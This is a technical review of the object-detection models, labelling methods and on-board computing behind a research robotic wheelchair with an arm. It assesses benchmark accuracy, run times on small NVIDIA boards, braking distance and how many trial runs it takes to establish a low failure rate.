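With an error of 2 pixels, a 10-by-10-pixel box has an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, and passes four of the ten thresholds, while a 40-by-40 box has an overlap of 38/42, or 0.90, and passes nine. The door button in the earlier calculation, about 11 centimetres across, is 40 pixels wide at 1.6 metres and 10 pixels wide at 6.4 metres. The medium-sized RF-DETR divides its images into patches 16 pixels wide, so at 6.4 metres the button would fill less than one patch.

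AP is stricter here than the task requires. At 6.4 metres, a 2-pixel error moves the target by about 2 centimetres, which still leaves it on the button. The chair also has to come closer before the arm can press anything.

In another respect AP is too lenient, because it depends only on the order in which the detector ranks its boxes. A detector that gives real cups a confidence of 0.3 and bowls 0.2 can score as well as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but a wheelchair has to act on a fixed confidence cut-off. Carion and colleagues make this criticism of AP in their work on SAM 3, and their benchmark ignores predictions with a confidence below 0.5.

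### RF-DETR's scores by size

Robinson and colleagues tested RF-DETR on two benchmarks. COCO covers 80 kinds of everyday objects, with about 118,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for scoring. Cups and refrigerators are among the 80, but curbs and door buttons are not. RF100-VL consists of 100 datasets from fields including medicine, farming and waste collection. The researchers trained the detector on each dataset in turn and averaged the scores.

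| RF-DETR size | Image width on COCO (pixels) | COCO, all objects | COCO, small objects | COCO, large objects | RF100-VL, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 384 | 48.0 | 25.2 | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| Small | 512 | 52.9 | 32.0 | 73.0 | 60.9 |
| Medium | 576 | 54.7 | 36.1 | 73.8 | 61.7 |
| Large | 704 | 56.5 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 62.0 |
| XL | 700 | 58.6 | 40.3 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| 2XL | 880 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

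COCO counts an object as small if it covers fewer than 32 by 32 pixels and as large if it covers more than 96 by 96. The example button starts to count as small at a distance of about 2 metres. The medium model's accuracy on small objects differs from its accuracy on large ones by almost 38 points, far more than the gap between any two sizes of the detector.

A larger input image, like a better backbone, narrows the gap in accuracy between small and large objects. The medium and large models have the same backbone and differ only in the size of the image they process. On COCO, the larger image adds 2.9 points for small objects and 0.1 for large ones. The nano model shrinks a photograph 640 pixels wide to 384, which reduces a 20-pixel button to 12. If the chair's computer can only run a small model, accuracy will fall most for distant objects.

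The RF100-VL scores are more relevant than the COCO scores because the Pittsburgh team also trains a detector on its own collection with its own list of objects. They are higher, probably because each RF100-VL dataset has only a few kinds of objects to tell apart. They are also less likely to be inflated, because RF100-VL keeps separate images for the final test, whereas Robinson and colleagues chose RF-DETR's configurations on the same COCO images that they used for scoring. However, several of RF-DETR's developers helped create RF100-VL, so it isn't an independent benchmark.

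D-FINE, a competing detector that doesn't use DINOv2, is about as accurate as RF-DETR. At medium size, it scores 55.0 on COCO against RF-DETR's 54.7, and 60.6 on RF100-VL against 61.7. D-FINE is slightly better on small objects in both tests. RF-DETR's most impressive lead is 5.3 points on COCO, over the nano version of D-FINE. But Robinson and colleagues first trained RF-DETR on Objects365, a large collection of labelled photographs, and D-FINE's developers did not do this with their nano version. A team that wanted to avoid Meta's models could therefore build a detector of similar accuracy.

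### What DINOv2 adds

A comparison between finished detectors mixes the effect of the backbone with those of many other design choices. Robinson and colleagues largely avoided this problem when they compared four backbones on COCO and again on RF20-VL, a set of 20 datasets.

| Backbone | COCO, all | COCO, small | COCO, large | RF20-VL, all | RF20-VL, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (Meta) | 54.3 | 35.8 | 72.3 | 65.2 | 37.8 |
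| SAM 2's backbone (Meta) | 53.6 | 33.3 | 71.0 | 65.2 | 37.8 |
| CAEv2 | 52.3 | 32.3 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 33.8 |
| SigLIPv2 (Google) | 50.4 | 28.0 | 73.0 | 62.2 | 28.9 |

The best available estimate of Meta's contribution to a detector like the wheelchair's is DINOv2's two-point lead on COCO over CAEv2, the backbone it replaced. That is about the size of the step from the small RF-DETR to the medium one. The lead is 2.0 points at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and 2.5 points at 0.75, so some of the gain comes from tighter boxes. Even if all of it came from finding more objects, the detector would find about two more in every hundred. A wheelchair user would probably not notice the difference in ordinary use.

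The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The DINOv2 version has 32 million weights and the CAEv2 version 28 million, so some of DINOv2's lead may come from its larger network. SigLIPv2 uses patches 32 pixels wide, more than twice the width of DINOv2's, which would explain why it scores lowest on small objects and highest on large ones. Robinson and colleagues give one score per backbone, without a margin of error, so the 0.7-point difference between DINOv2 and SAM 2's backbone could be chance.

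The published results give little support to the researchers' remark that DINOv2 helps a good deal when the training set is small, as RAMMP's is likely to be. The researchers do not break their results down by training set size, and DINOv2's lead over CAEv2 falls to 0.8 points on RF20-VL, which is closer to the small-data case than COCO is.

The advantage shrinks less for small objects, where it is 3.5 points on COCO and 4.0 on RF20-VL. DINOv2 is therefore most likely to help the wheelchair with distant buttons and other things that occupy few pixels. A cup within the arm's reach is usually a large object, for which the choice of backbone matters less.

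### DINOv3 and SAM 3

DINOv3's best result on COCO is 66.1, about six points above the 2XL version of RF-DETR. Siméoni and colleagues obtained it by keeping the weights of their largest network fixed and training a detector with 100 million weights on top. They also processed each photograph at several sizes; with a single size, the score is 65.6. The strongest earlier system in their comparison reached 66.0 under similar conditions, so the improvement is tiny, and they describe COCO as "mostly saturated". The more notable result is that one fixed backbone, which other tasks can share, matched backbones adjusted specifically for detection.

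DINOv3 has a clearer lead when the pictures are unusual. COCO-O shows the same kinds of objects as COCO, but in six unfamiliar types of image. DINOv3 scores 66.4 on it, and the next best system scores 64.0. This is encouraging for a machine that has to work in homes its developers have never seen, though COCO-O doesn't reproduce conditions such as a dim kitchen seen from a wheelchair.

Siméoni and colleagues also tested how well the features follow an object through a video. They supplied the correct masks for the first frame, and software carried the labels to later frames by matching similar patches. On the DAVIS collection of videos, DINOv3 scored 83.3 out of 100 and DINOv2 scored 76.6. This result is directly relevant to the chair's detector, which lacks temporal consistency. However, the DINOv3 network in this test was several times larger than the DINOv2 network, and both were far larger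 than the backbone in the medium RF-DETR. Neither research team put DINOv3 into RF-DETR, so the gain from the planned upgrade is unknown.

SAM 3 scored 56.4 on COCO when given only the names of the objects, almost the same as the large version of RF-DETR, which Robinson and colleagues trained on COCO's own labels. Carion and colleagues built a harder benchmark with a far wider range of names. The benchmark's score combines how accurately a model decides whether a named object is in the picture with how well its masks fit. SAM 3 scored 54.1, the best earlier model 24.6, and people about 72.8.

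On RF100-VL, SAM 3 scores 15.2 when given only object names and 36.5 after training on ten examples, compared with about 62 for RF-DETR trained on the full training sets. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that SAM 3 has trouble with specialised concepts, such as types of aircraft and medical terms, especially in unusual kinds of images such as thermal pictures. The model should recognise a "cup" but is less certain to recognise a "door button", because the plates that open automatic doors vary in shape and appear unlabelled in many photographs.

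Giving SAM 3 an example helps it find objects when a name isn't enough. On COCO images that contain the requested object, it scored 58.8 from the name alone and 78.1 when the researchers also drew a box around one instance. Some of that rise is probably automatic, because the boxed object is one of the objects to find.

### Automatic labels compared with human labels

The accuracy of the wheelchair's detector also depends on how good SAM's labels are. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 trained the same detector on human and automatic labels. None of them used RF-DETR, but most of the problems they found would affect any detector.

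The simplest comparison is in *SAM3-Assisted Training of Lightweight YOLO Models for Precision Pig Farming*. Faria, Pereira and colleagues (2026) gave SAM 3 the word "Pig" and had it label 1,704 images from cameras above the pens. They trained three sizes of YOLOv8, a fast and widely used detector, once on these labels and once on expert labels, then tested all six models on 426 other images labeled by experts. The largest model scored 91.7 when trained on expert labels and 79.4 when trained on SAM 3's labels. SAM 3 itself scored 80.7 on the same test images.

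At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the difference was much smaller, 99.0 against 93.6. The automatic labels therefore included most of the pigs, but many of the boxes fitted badly. A loose box is usually accurate enough for pressing a large button but may not be for grasping a handle.

The results also varied by scene. The middle-sized detector trained on SAM 3's labels scored between 96 and 100 at the 0.5 threshold where bars separated the animals into stalls, but 78 in pens where piglets lay on top of one another or behind metal bars. A shelf of mugs, or a cup behind a kettle, presents the same difficulty. Conditions were otherwise favourable because the training and test images came from the same fixed cameras, while a wheelchair's cameras move through different rooms.

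Part of the gap may come from the annotators' habits. If they box only the visible part of a pig and SAM 3 draws its boxes differently, a detector trained on their labels has an advantage in a test they also labelled. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reduces this advantage by scoring detectors on a separate set of annotations. The researchers trained three detectors on full human labels and on several sets of automatic labels, which they produced with Grounding DINO and a small share of hand-labelled images. On COCO, no detector's score varied by more than 1.6 points between sets of labels. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, one detector's score ranged from 14.3 to 30.1. Automatic labels can thus be nearly as good as human ones for common objects in ordinary photographs, but not in every setting.

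Accuracy falls much further when the names are specialised. In *Adapt, Label, Distill*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SAM 3 on six datasets, including one that requires distinguishing breeds of pig. SAM 3 scored 2.4 on that dataset from the names alone, compared with 80.7 at the farm when the word was just "Pig". Its average over the six datasets was 14.9.

Yang and colleagues then trained SAM 3 further on a human-labelled subset of about 5% of the images, with at least ten examples of each kind of object. They used the resulting model to label the remaining images and trained a small detector on all of them. They compared this detector with two others of the same design, one trained on the 5% subset alone and the other on a full set of human labels.

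| Training labels | Average of six datasets | Sorting rubbish | X-ray images | Breeds of pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% human labels only | 45.7 | 30.8 | 73.0 | 60.8 |
| 5% human labels, the rest from SAM 3 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 69.8 | 61.7 |
| All human labels | 57.3 | 54.1 | 77.1 | 72.6 |

On average, the automatic labels recovered about half of the accuracy the detector lost from having so few human labels. They recovered nearly all of it for rubbish and almost none for breeds of pig, and they made the detector worse on X-rays. The extra training of SAM 3 was essential. In a test on the rubbish images with a smaller detector, labels from SAM 3 without that training gave a score of 32.7, about the same as the 32.5 from the hand-labelled images alone. Training SAM 3 first raised the score to 48.9. For RAMMP, these results support labelling a few hundred door buttons by hand before having the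 model label the rest.

Automatic labelling is popular because it is cheap. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) estimated that an annotation service would charge about $124,000 to draw boxes around 3.4 million objects in four public datasets, while a model could do the work for little more than $1 of computer time. The researchers, from the data-software company Voxel51 and the University of Michigan, carried out 445 training runs with labels from three models, none of which was SAM. They concluded that automatic labels are a viable alternative on several of the datasets.

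In these tests, labels agreed best with human ones when the confidence cut-off was fairly low, at 0.33 on average. Keeping only the boxes about which the model is very confident, in order to get clean labels, leaves many real objects unlabelled. With Grounding DINO on a dataset of common objects, agreement with human labels, measured by combining precision and recall, fell from 0.76 to 0.03 when the cut-off was raised from 0.5 to 0.9.

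Since training treats unlabelled objects as background, consistent omissions do more harm than occasional ones. If SAM misses one cup in ten at random, the detector can still learn from the other nine. If SAM misses nearly every clear drinking glass, training pushes the detector to ignore clear glasses, with almost no examples to correct it. Labelling more images with SAM would repeat the same omissions. A larger detector doesn't solve the problem either. At the pig farm, all three sizes scored between 76.7 and 79.4, slightly below SAM 3 itself.

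Yang and colleagues try to limit this damage by keeping SAM 3's uncertain boxes but marking them to be ignored during training, so that a doubtful glass counts neither as a glass nor as background. This improved results by only about 0.1 points, and it cannot help with objects for which SAM 3 proposed no box.

SAM 3 learns a new subject better from automatic labels that have been checked. Carion and colleagues removed all food and drink from the model's training data, then taught it that subject with three sets of labels. Unchecked automatic labels helped a little. Labels that other AI models had checked for bad masks and missing objects helped far more, and with enough images they nearly matched labels that people had checked and corrected. When the training did not also include high-quality data on other subjects, the AI-checked labels fell further behind, mainly because they still left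 out some objects.

People also need to label the test images. If SAM labels those too and misses the clear glasses, a detector that misses the same glasses will be scored as correct.

### A missed cup and a missed curb

AP gives every kind of object the same weight. A detector that scores 90 for cups, 90 for door buttons and 30 for curbs averages 70, the same as one that scores 70 for each. The second would be much safer on a wheelchair. Someone whose chair misses a cup can ask again or point to it, but a missed curb could tip the chair over. A false alarm about a curb only makes the chair stop unnecessarily. For curbs, the most useful figure would be recall at the cut-off the chair uses, even if precision is lower. RAMMP has not published this figure.

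A box also describes a curb poorly. If the chair approaches at an angle, the curb runs diagonally across the image, and a box around it contains mostly road and pavement. The detector could score well without locating the exact edge. Masks and depth sensors are better suited to that, and depth sensors may also reveal a curb that the detector misses. A benchmark made of photographs doesn't measure this backup.

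COCO and RF100-VL also score each image separately, while a wheelchair's cameras supply a continuous stream. Two detectors with the same AP could each miss a curb in 10% of frames but differ in when they miss it. If the first detector's misses are independent, the chance of missing the curb in five frames in a row is 1 in 100,000, and software that combines the frames would almost never overlook it. If the second detector misses the curb because it is in shadow, it may do so in every frame until the wheels reach the edge.

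## Speed and reliability on a battery-powered computer

Recognising a curb helps only if the chair still has room to stop. Meta gives no run times and doesn't name the chair's computer. NVIDIA supplies processors for the project, so its Jetson range of small computers for robots is the closest comparison. Several research teams have timed DINOv2, DINOv3 and SAM on Jetson boards, and two companies have timed RF-DETR.

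### On the chair or on a server

A server can run a model faster than a wheelchair's computer, but the chair has to send each image and wait for the answer. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with mobile robots and robotic arms. In one test, two arms had to pass a tape from one to the other and put it in a box. With a nearby computer and an almost perfect network, they succeeded in 80% of attempts. When the researchers added an average delay of 10 milliseconds in each direction, success fell to 70%. If the researchers made 20 attempts per condition, as in their main tests, the difference is only two attempts and could be chance. Network capacity was a clearer problem, because the three cameras needed about 100 megabits per second and compressing the video made the arms less successful.

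Large models can still do better on a server. The same arms succeeded in only 30% of attempts when a Jetson AGX Orin, one of the more powerful boards, ran the control model. The arms moved in jerks, and the board took 440 ms to compute each set of movements, compared with 60 ms for a data-centre processor.

RF-DETR is far smaller, so the case for running it on the chair is stronger. The medium version takes 4.4 ms per image on an NVIDIA T4, a data-centre processor. A network delay of 10 ms each way would bring the total to about 24 ms, plus the time to transmit the image. On a Jetson Orin NX, the detector takes about 23 ms. Running it on the chair is therefore no slower, and it doesn't depend on a connection.

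The main constraints are power and memory. According to *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026), a Jetson Orin Nano uses 7 to 15 watts and an AGX Orin uses 15 to 60. If a wheelchair's battery holds 1,200 watt-hours, a 15-watt computer would use 15% of it over 12 hours and a 60-watt computer would use 60%, leaving much less for the motors and the arm. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and the heat sinks and fans that remove it add weight.

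Memory limits which models can run together. Pohland and colleagues needed about 50 gigabytes for a full set of mapping, planning, navigation and arm-control software, but their AGX Orin had only 32. The medium RF-DETR has about 34 million weights, which take up less than 0.1 gigabytes at two bytes each. The current detector is therefore unlikely to run short of memory, but there could be a shortage if the team adds SAM 3.1 and a language model.

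### Measured run times

Roboflow, which developed RF-DETR, timed it on Jetson boards in its *Inference Benchmarks*. Embedl, a company that optimises models for small computers, has also timed it on Jetson boards. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) timed a DINO-based system that flags unfamiliar objects on roads and railways. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) used the smallest version of the original SAM to measure cucumbers.

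| Model | Computer | Time per image | Power draw | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR medium | NVIDIA T4 (data centre) | 4.4 ms | Not given | Robinson and colleagues |
| RF-DETR medium | Jetson Orin NX | 23 ms | Not given | Roboflow |
| RF-DETR Base | Jetson Orin Nano Super | 15 ms | Not given | Embedl |
| Small DINOv2, full system | Jetson AGX Orin | 13 ms | 33 W (graphics processor) | de Martino and colleagues |
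| Small DINOv3, full system | Jetson AGX Orin | 22 ms | 33 W (graphics processor) | de Martino and colleagues |
| SAM, smallest version | Jetson Orin Nano | 2,680 ms | 10 W (whole board) | Kaur and colleagues |

The medium RF-DETR took about five times as long on the Orin NX as on the T4. The two teams measured differently, so the processors may not explain the whole gap. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports 25 ms for a similar detector, RT-DETR R50, on a Jetson Orin Nano. Robinson and colleagues measured 8.5 ms for it on the T4, about a third as long. If the wheelchair's computer is similar to these Jetsons, a reasonable guess is that it would take three to five times as long as the T4.

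The software used to run a model can affect its speed as much as the board does. Roboflow's 23 ms depends on TensorRT, an NVIDIA program that compiles a model for a particular processor. Without it, the same detector took 91 ms on the same board. De Martino and colleagues' original system took 240 ms per image, largely because it calculated its final scores on the board's general-purpose processor. They moved that step to the graphics processor and compiled the whole system, which cut the time to 13 ms with the same DINOv2 backbone.

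SAM takes 2.7 seconds to produce its first mask on the Orin Nano, which is too slow for avoiding obstacles. At 2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, a chair would travel more than 5 metres in that time. The delay doesn't affect RAMMP's current use of SAM, because the team can label its training images on any computer and wait for the results.

The planned upgrade to SAM 3.1 is harder to judge. Meta reports that it processes 32 frames per second with a medium number of objects on an H100, a data-centre processor, up from 16 for SAM 3. With 128 objects, it is about seven times faster than SAM 3. These gains come from tracking many objects together, so they would do little for someone who wants the chair to track one cup.

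On a desktop graphics card, an RTX 4080, SAM 3 takes 336 ms to search an image for three named things, such as cups, door buttons and curbs. It runs its large backbone again for each name, although the image hasn't changed. In *Detect Anything in Real Time*, Turkcan (2026) ran the backbone once, searched for all three names together and compiled the model, which cut the time to 60 ms without retraining. Smaller images allowed more than 30 frames per second, but accuracy on small objects fell by more than two-thirds. A Jetson board would probably be slower than the RTX 4080.

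Compact versions are another option. *EdgeTAM* (2025) describes a video tracker modelled on SAM 2 that runs 22 times faster than SAM 2 on an iPhone. *PicoSAM3* (2026) describes a network with 1.37 million weights, small enough to run inside a camera's image sensor. Meta mentions neither in connection with RAMMP.

### Lower precision

Most of the fast times above depend on reduced numerical precision. Engineers usually start with weights stored as 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Storing them as 16-bit numbers keeps about three digits, halves the memory and lets many processors calculate much faster. On the T4, this conversion cut the medium RF-DETR's time from 20.5 to 4.4 ms and lowered its average precision only from 54.8 to 54.7. On a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a fruit detector's time fell from 12.1 to 6.2 ms and its power draw fell too, according to *Towards Practical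 Precision Agriculture* (2026).

The conversion can also ruin a model's accuracy. When Robinson and colleagues converted the rival detector D-FINE to 16 bits in the simplest way, its score fell from 55.1 to 0.5. They restored it to 55.0 by changing a setting in the export code. Many earlier papers reported the speed of a 16-bit model alongside the accuracy of the 32-bit original, which would have hidden such a drop.

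Turkcan traced a similar failure in SAM 3. Each 16-bit matrix multiplication added a rounding error of about 0.0001, and the errors grew as the features passed through the backbone's 32 blocks. By the end, the features had a similarity of 0.058 to the correct ones, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The broken backbone ran in 26 ms and the corrected one in 53 ms, so a developer who checked only speed would have picked the broken one.

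DINOv3 also has trouble with 16-bit numbers. De Martino and colleagues had to run it at 32 bits because its encoding of each patch's position became unstable after compilation. At equal precision it was slightly faster than DINOv2, but DINOv2 could use 16 bits, so it finished in 13 ms instead of 22. In *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026), the large DINOv3 also needed 32 bits throughout on a Jetson Orin Nano, while the large DINOv2 needed them only in part of the network. Upgrading the chair to DINOv3 could therefore slow its image processing. The problem may be temporary, since Turkcan fixed SAM 3 partly by rewriting its position calculation.

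Some engineers go further and use 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. The software divides each number $x$ by a step size $s$ and rounds the result:

$$q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right)$$

Kaur and colleagues found that this method can round all of a detector's confidence scores to zero. Their detector put box coordinates, which run from 0 to 640, and confidence scores, which run from 0 to 1, in the same block of numbers with a single step size, $s$. To cover 640 pixels in 255 steps, $s$ must be at least 2.51. A confidence of 0.85 then becomes $\mathrm{round}(0.34)$, which is 0, and even a perfect score of 1 rounds to 0. The 8-bit detector was the fastest they tested on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, but it found nothing in any image. Keeping the final layers at 32 bits restored its detections but removed most of the extra speed.

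RF-DETR can run slightly faster at 8 bits. Embedl reports that its 8-bit version of RF-DETR Base takes 11.8 ms, compared with 14.8 ms at 16 bits. For a wheelchair, saving 3 ms is a small benefit given that another conversion could fail. Meta says engineers use lower precision "when appropriate" and sometimes give up some detail at the edges of objects. They have to test the converted model on the chair's own computer with labelled images to find out whether the conversion worked.

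### Short tests and continuous use

A processor slows down, or throttles, when it draws too much power or gets too hot. Throttling makes timings inconsistent, so Robinson and colleagues paused for 200 ms between images, which meant the T4 was processing images for only about 2% of the test. This method gives a fair comparison between detectors, but the researchers state that it doesn't measure sustained use. Without pauses, the medium RF-DETR took 4.7 ms instead of 4.4 ms. That slowdown is small, but a server is cooled very differently from a computer in a box under a wheelchair seat.

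Heat tests on small boards are encouraging but limited. Kaur and colleagues ran a Raspberry Pi without a fan for 30 minutes in a 21 °C room. It reached 53 °C, well below the 80 °C at which it throttles, and did not slow down. The fruit detector's Jetson peaked at 54 °C with fixed cooling. Neither test reproduces the conditions in a closed housing on a hot pavement, and the Raspberry Pi uses much less power than the Jetson boards likely to run RF-DETR quickly.

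Lowering the power limit doesn't necessarily save energy. In the cucumber study, the Orin Nano drew 29% less power in its 7-watt mode than in its 15-watt mode but took 2.4 times as long, so each measurement used 73% more energy. Excluding the energy the board would have used while idle, the increase was 16%, which is the fairer figure for a wheelchair whose computer stays on all day.

A wheelchair's computer also runs more than one program. *Agibot* (2026) describes a farm robot with three vision models that, when tested one at a time, ran almost as fast on cheaper boards as on an AGX Orin. The researchers kept the AGX Orin because it was the only board they had shown could run all three models together at the required rate.

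The detector may cause only a small part of the total delay. *Robust 2D Traversability Mapping for Construction AMRs* (2026) describes a construction robot with an AGX Orin, on which the vision model took 23 ms per image. The whole process, including combining the images with laser measurements and updating a map, averaged 89 ms. The robot was supposed to update its map every 100 ms, but the slowest 1% of updates took at least 119 ms.

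Rare delays can cause collisions even when the average update time is short. Pohland and colleagues had a small robot turn a corner and avoid an obstacle that wasn't on its map. It succeeded in all 20 attempts with the larger Jetson boards but in only 14 with an Orin Nano. The Nano's average update time was about the same, but some updates took up to half a second. A wheelchair moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre in half a second. RAMMP's developers would therefore need to publish the slowest update times, measured with all the chair's software running, as well as the average.

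### How far the chair travels before it reacts

Suppose the chair has six cameras to cover every direction, and the computer processes one image at a time. At 4.4 ms each, a full sweep takes 26 ms. On a board five times slower, it takes 132 ms. If $v$ is the chair's speed, $n$ the number of cameras, $k$ the slowdown and $t$ the time per image on the T4, the distance travelled during a sweep is

$$d = v\,n\,k\,t = 2 \times 6 \times 5 \times 0.0044 = 0.26 \text{ metres}$$

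The camera count, speed and slowdown are assumptions. With a slowdown of three, the distance would be 16 centimetres. If a child steps into view just after the relevant camera has taken its picture, the system must wait for the next sweep and then process the new image. At the fivefold slowdown, that takes up to 154 milliseconds, enough time for the wheelchair to travel 31 centimetres.

The chair also travels some distance while braking. If it slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs $v^2/(2 \times 2)$ metres to stop, which is 1 metre from full speed. Adding the 26 centimetres it travels during a sweep brings the total to 1.26 metres. Doubling the computer's speed would save 13 centimetres. Halving the chair's speed would cut the total to 38 centimetres, because the braking distance falls to a quarter. Slowing down near people and curbs would therefore shorten the total much more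 than using a faster vision model.

The software could also alternate between the front camera and the others, which would update the front camera's results about every 44 ms but the other cameras' results less often. Processing the images in batches, which Meta says keeps its models fast, may help less. On a data-centre processor, Pohland and colleagues found that SAM took almost four times as long for four images as for one. RF-DETR might benefit more, but nobody has published that measurement for a Jetson board.

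### Flickering detections

Even a fast detector can lack temporal consistency, meaning that its results are unsteady from one image to the next. The team still has to fix this problem. Suppose the chair acts on detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, and a cup scores 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 in three consecutive images. The chair would detect the cup, lose it and detect it again, although the scores hardly differ. An arm that follows these results directly might stop and start.

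Tracking links the detections of one object over time. A simple tracker matches the boxes in a new image to those they overlap most in the last one, and keeps an object for a few images after the detector loses it. This works poorly if the boxes move too far between images. The door button in the earlier example has a box 80 pixels wide. If the chair turns at 90 degrees per second, a button near the centre of the image moves about 126 pixels during a 132 ms sweep, so its new box doesn't overlap the old one. The tracker then has to use the chair's motion to predict where the button will be.

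Smoothing combines the confidence scores from several images. One common method updates a running score $s$ with each new confidence $c$:

$$s_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,c + 0.7\,s_{\text{old}}$$

If the system has steadily detected a cup with a confidence of 0.9, missing it in one image lowers its running score to 0.63, and the system still counts the cup as detected. A false detection with a confidence of 0.9 in a single image gets a running score of only 0.27, so the system ignores it.

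The same rule delays real detections. When a curb first appears with a confidence of 0.9, the running score rises to 0.27, 0.46 and then 0.59, so the chair does not react until the third image. The images are 132 ms apart, so waiting for two more takes 264 ms, during which the chair travels another 53 centimetres.

A similar rule caused most of the delay in a voice-control system for drones, described in *Normalise or condition?* (2026). On a Jetson Orin NX, the neural network processed each 100 ms of sound in a few milliseconds, but the system waited for two results in a row to agree, which took about 200 ms.

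The wheelchair can use different rules for different objects. It could slow down the first time it detects a curb and speed up again only after several images without one. Before closing the gripper on a mug, it could wait for several matching detections, since the mug is usually standing still. Tracking needs a time limit in either case. If someone picks up the mug while the camera's view is blocked, a tracker that keeps the mug's old position for too long will send the arm to an empty spot on the table, or towards the person's hand.

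## Simulation, demonstrations and laboratory trials of the wheelchair

On 21 April 2026, after six months' work, HERL demonstrated a RAMMP prototype in public. A wheelchair user opened doors with the chair's robotic arm, fetched a coffee and drank some of it, and the chair climbed a curb. This is the best public evidence that the parts work together with a disabled person in the seat. In trials of an earlier chair, HERL tested less of the task but counted the failures.

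### The April prototype

D.J. Stemmler, a Pittsburgh disability activist who uses a wheelchair and consulted on the project, operated the prototype. She entered commands for the arm on a touch pad, Pittwire reports. The arm opened doors, picked up and carried a coffee from Starbucks, and brought the cup to her mouth.

Sensors in the seven-jointed arm measure each motor's position relative to its joint, which lets software calculate where the gripper is. Cameras find the object, and machine-learning software uses their images to guide the gripper. Pittwire doesn't name that software, so it is unclear whether DINOv2 or SAM was used in fetching the coffee.

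It is also unclear how much the arm did by itself. Stemmler may have tapped a picture of the cup and let the arm work out the rest, which would have relied heavily on the vision software, or she may have used the touch pad to steer the gripper by sight. Bringing the cup to her mouth also requires knowing where her mouth is, and Pittwire does not explain how the arm got that position.

The curb climb relied much more on mechanics. Two large central wheels drive the chair, and four smaller ones at the front and back steer and stabilize it. To climb, the chair lifts its two front wheels onto the pavement, then drives forward and lifts the central wheels onto the curb. Another push brings up the back wheels. To descend, it makes the same movements but lowers the wheels. Motors power all of these movements. A camera could help by measuring the curb and lining the chair up with it, but Pittwire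 doesn't report whether the software or Stemmler lined it up.

Pittwire does not report how long Stemmler's coffee task took. This is the most useful missing figure, because it would help measure progress towards Cooper's goal of everyday tasks like this taking a few seconds. The article also does not mention how often the team had rehearsed or how many attempts had failed.

### How many successes are enough

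Suppose the arm fails at a task with probability $p$, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that $n$ attempts in a row all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual 95% standard, a failure rate stops being plausible once it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible therefore satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

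$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

One successful sip is thus compatible with an arm that fails 19 times out of 20. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 runs without a failure, or about 470 with one failure.

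Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because someone who used the arm 20 times a day would have a failure about every five days. Fetching a coffee also involves several steps. If there are five and each works 99% of the time, the whole task works only about 95% of the time. The runs also have to vary, because 300 successes with one cup on one table would reveal little about how well the arm works in other people's kitchens.

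RAMMP has five years to design, build and test the chair, TribLive reports, and a prototype six months into that period is meant to show feasibility. Running 300 trials on a gripper that the engineers may soon replace would waste time. The demonstration established that an arm on a curb-climbing chair can bring a cup to its user's mouth, and problems in joining the parts are easier to deal with when found early. However, the team presumably practised beforehand, and publishing a count of those attempts would have taken almost no effort.

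Shared autonomy also makes some failures less serious. Todd Roberts of ATDev told Wessling and Demaitre that a user can correct the chair when it starts to make a wrong decision. If the gripper misses a cup, the result can then be only a short delay. But Roberts said that robots need a very different level of reliability when the user can't press an emergency stop or move out of the way. His co-founder Owen Kent gave the example of a robot bringing a fork towards the face of someone who is fully paralysed. For that task, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 might be a more suitable target, and demonstrating it would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

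### HERL's earlier machines

Users of MEBot, HERL's earlier curb-climbing chair, originally had to line it up squarely with the curb, which wheelchair users found difficult in HERL's usability tests. *Automated Curb Recognition and Negotiation for Robotic Wheelchairs* (Sivakanthan, Castagno and colleagues, 2021) described a system that lines the chair up automatically. Sivakanthan is now RAMMP's chief of staff, and his co-authors included Cooper and Candiotti, who lead the project.

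A depth camera behind the joystick measures the distance to points across the scene. Software groups these points into flat surfaces and takes the highest one as the pavement. It looks for straight edges on that surface and picks one close to the chair and roughly at right angles to its path. The difference in height between the road and the pavement gives the height of the curb. The chair turns, drives to a spot 0.7 metres from the curb, turns again to face it and begins to climb.

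This method uses geometry rather than a neural network trained to recognise curbs, so HERL produced its best published evidence on climbing curbs without models like Meta's.

The researchers tested the system in a laboratory with a 100-kilogram dummy in the seat. The curb was a platform 1.22 metres square and 8 inches high. They started the chair from 15 positions, three times each, and it found and climbed the curb in 42 of the 45 runs. All three failures came from one position, half a metre from the curb and towards its right side. The camera was on the right of the chair and could not see the front of the curb from there. In those three runs the chair never began to climb, which is much safer than climbing at a bad angle.

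The 93% success rate makes the trial look more informative than it was. Runs from the same position either all succeeded or all failed, so the repeats added little. Counting each position once gives one failure in 15, so it is still plausible that the failure rate from other positions is as high as 28%.

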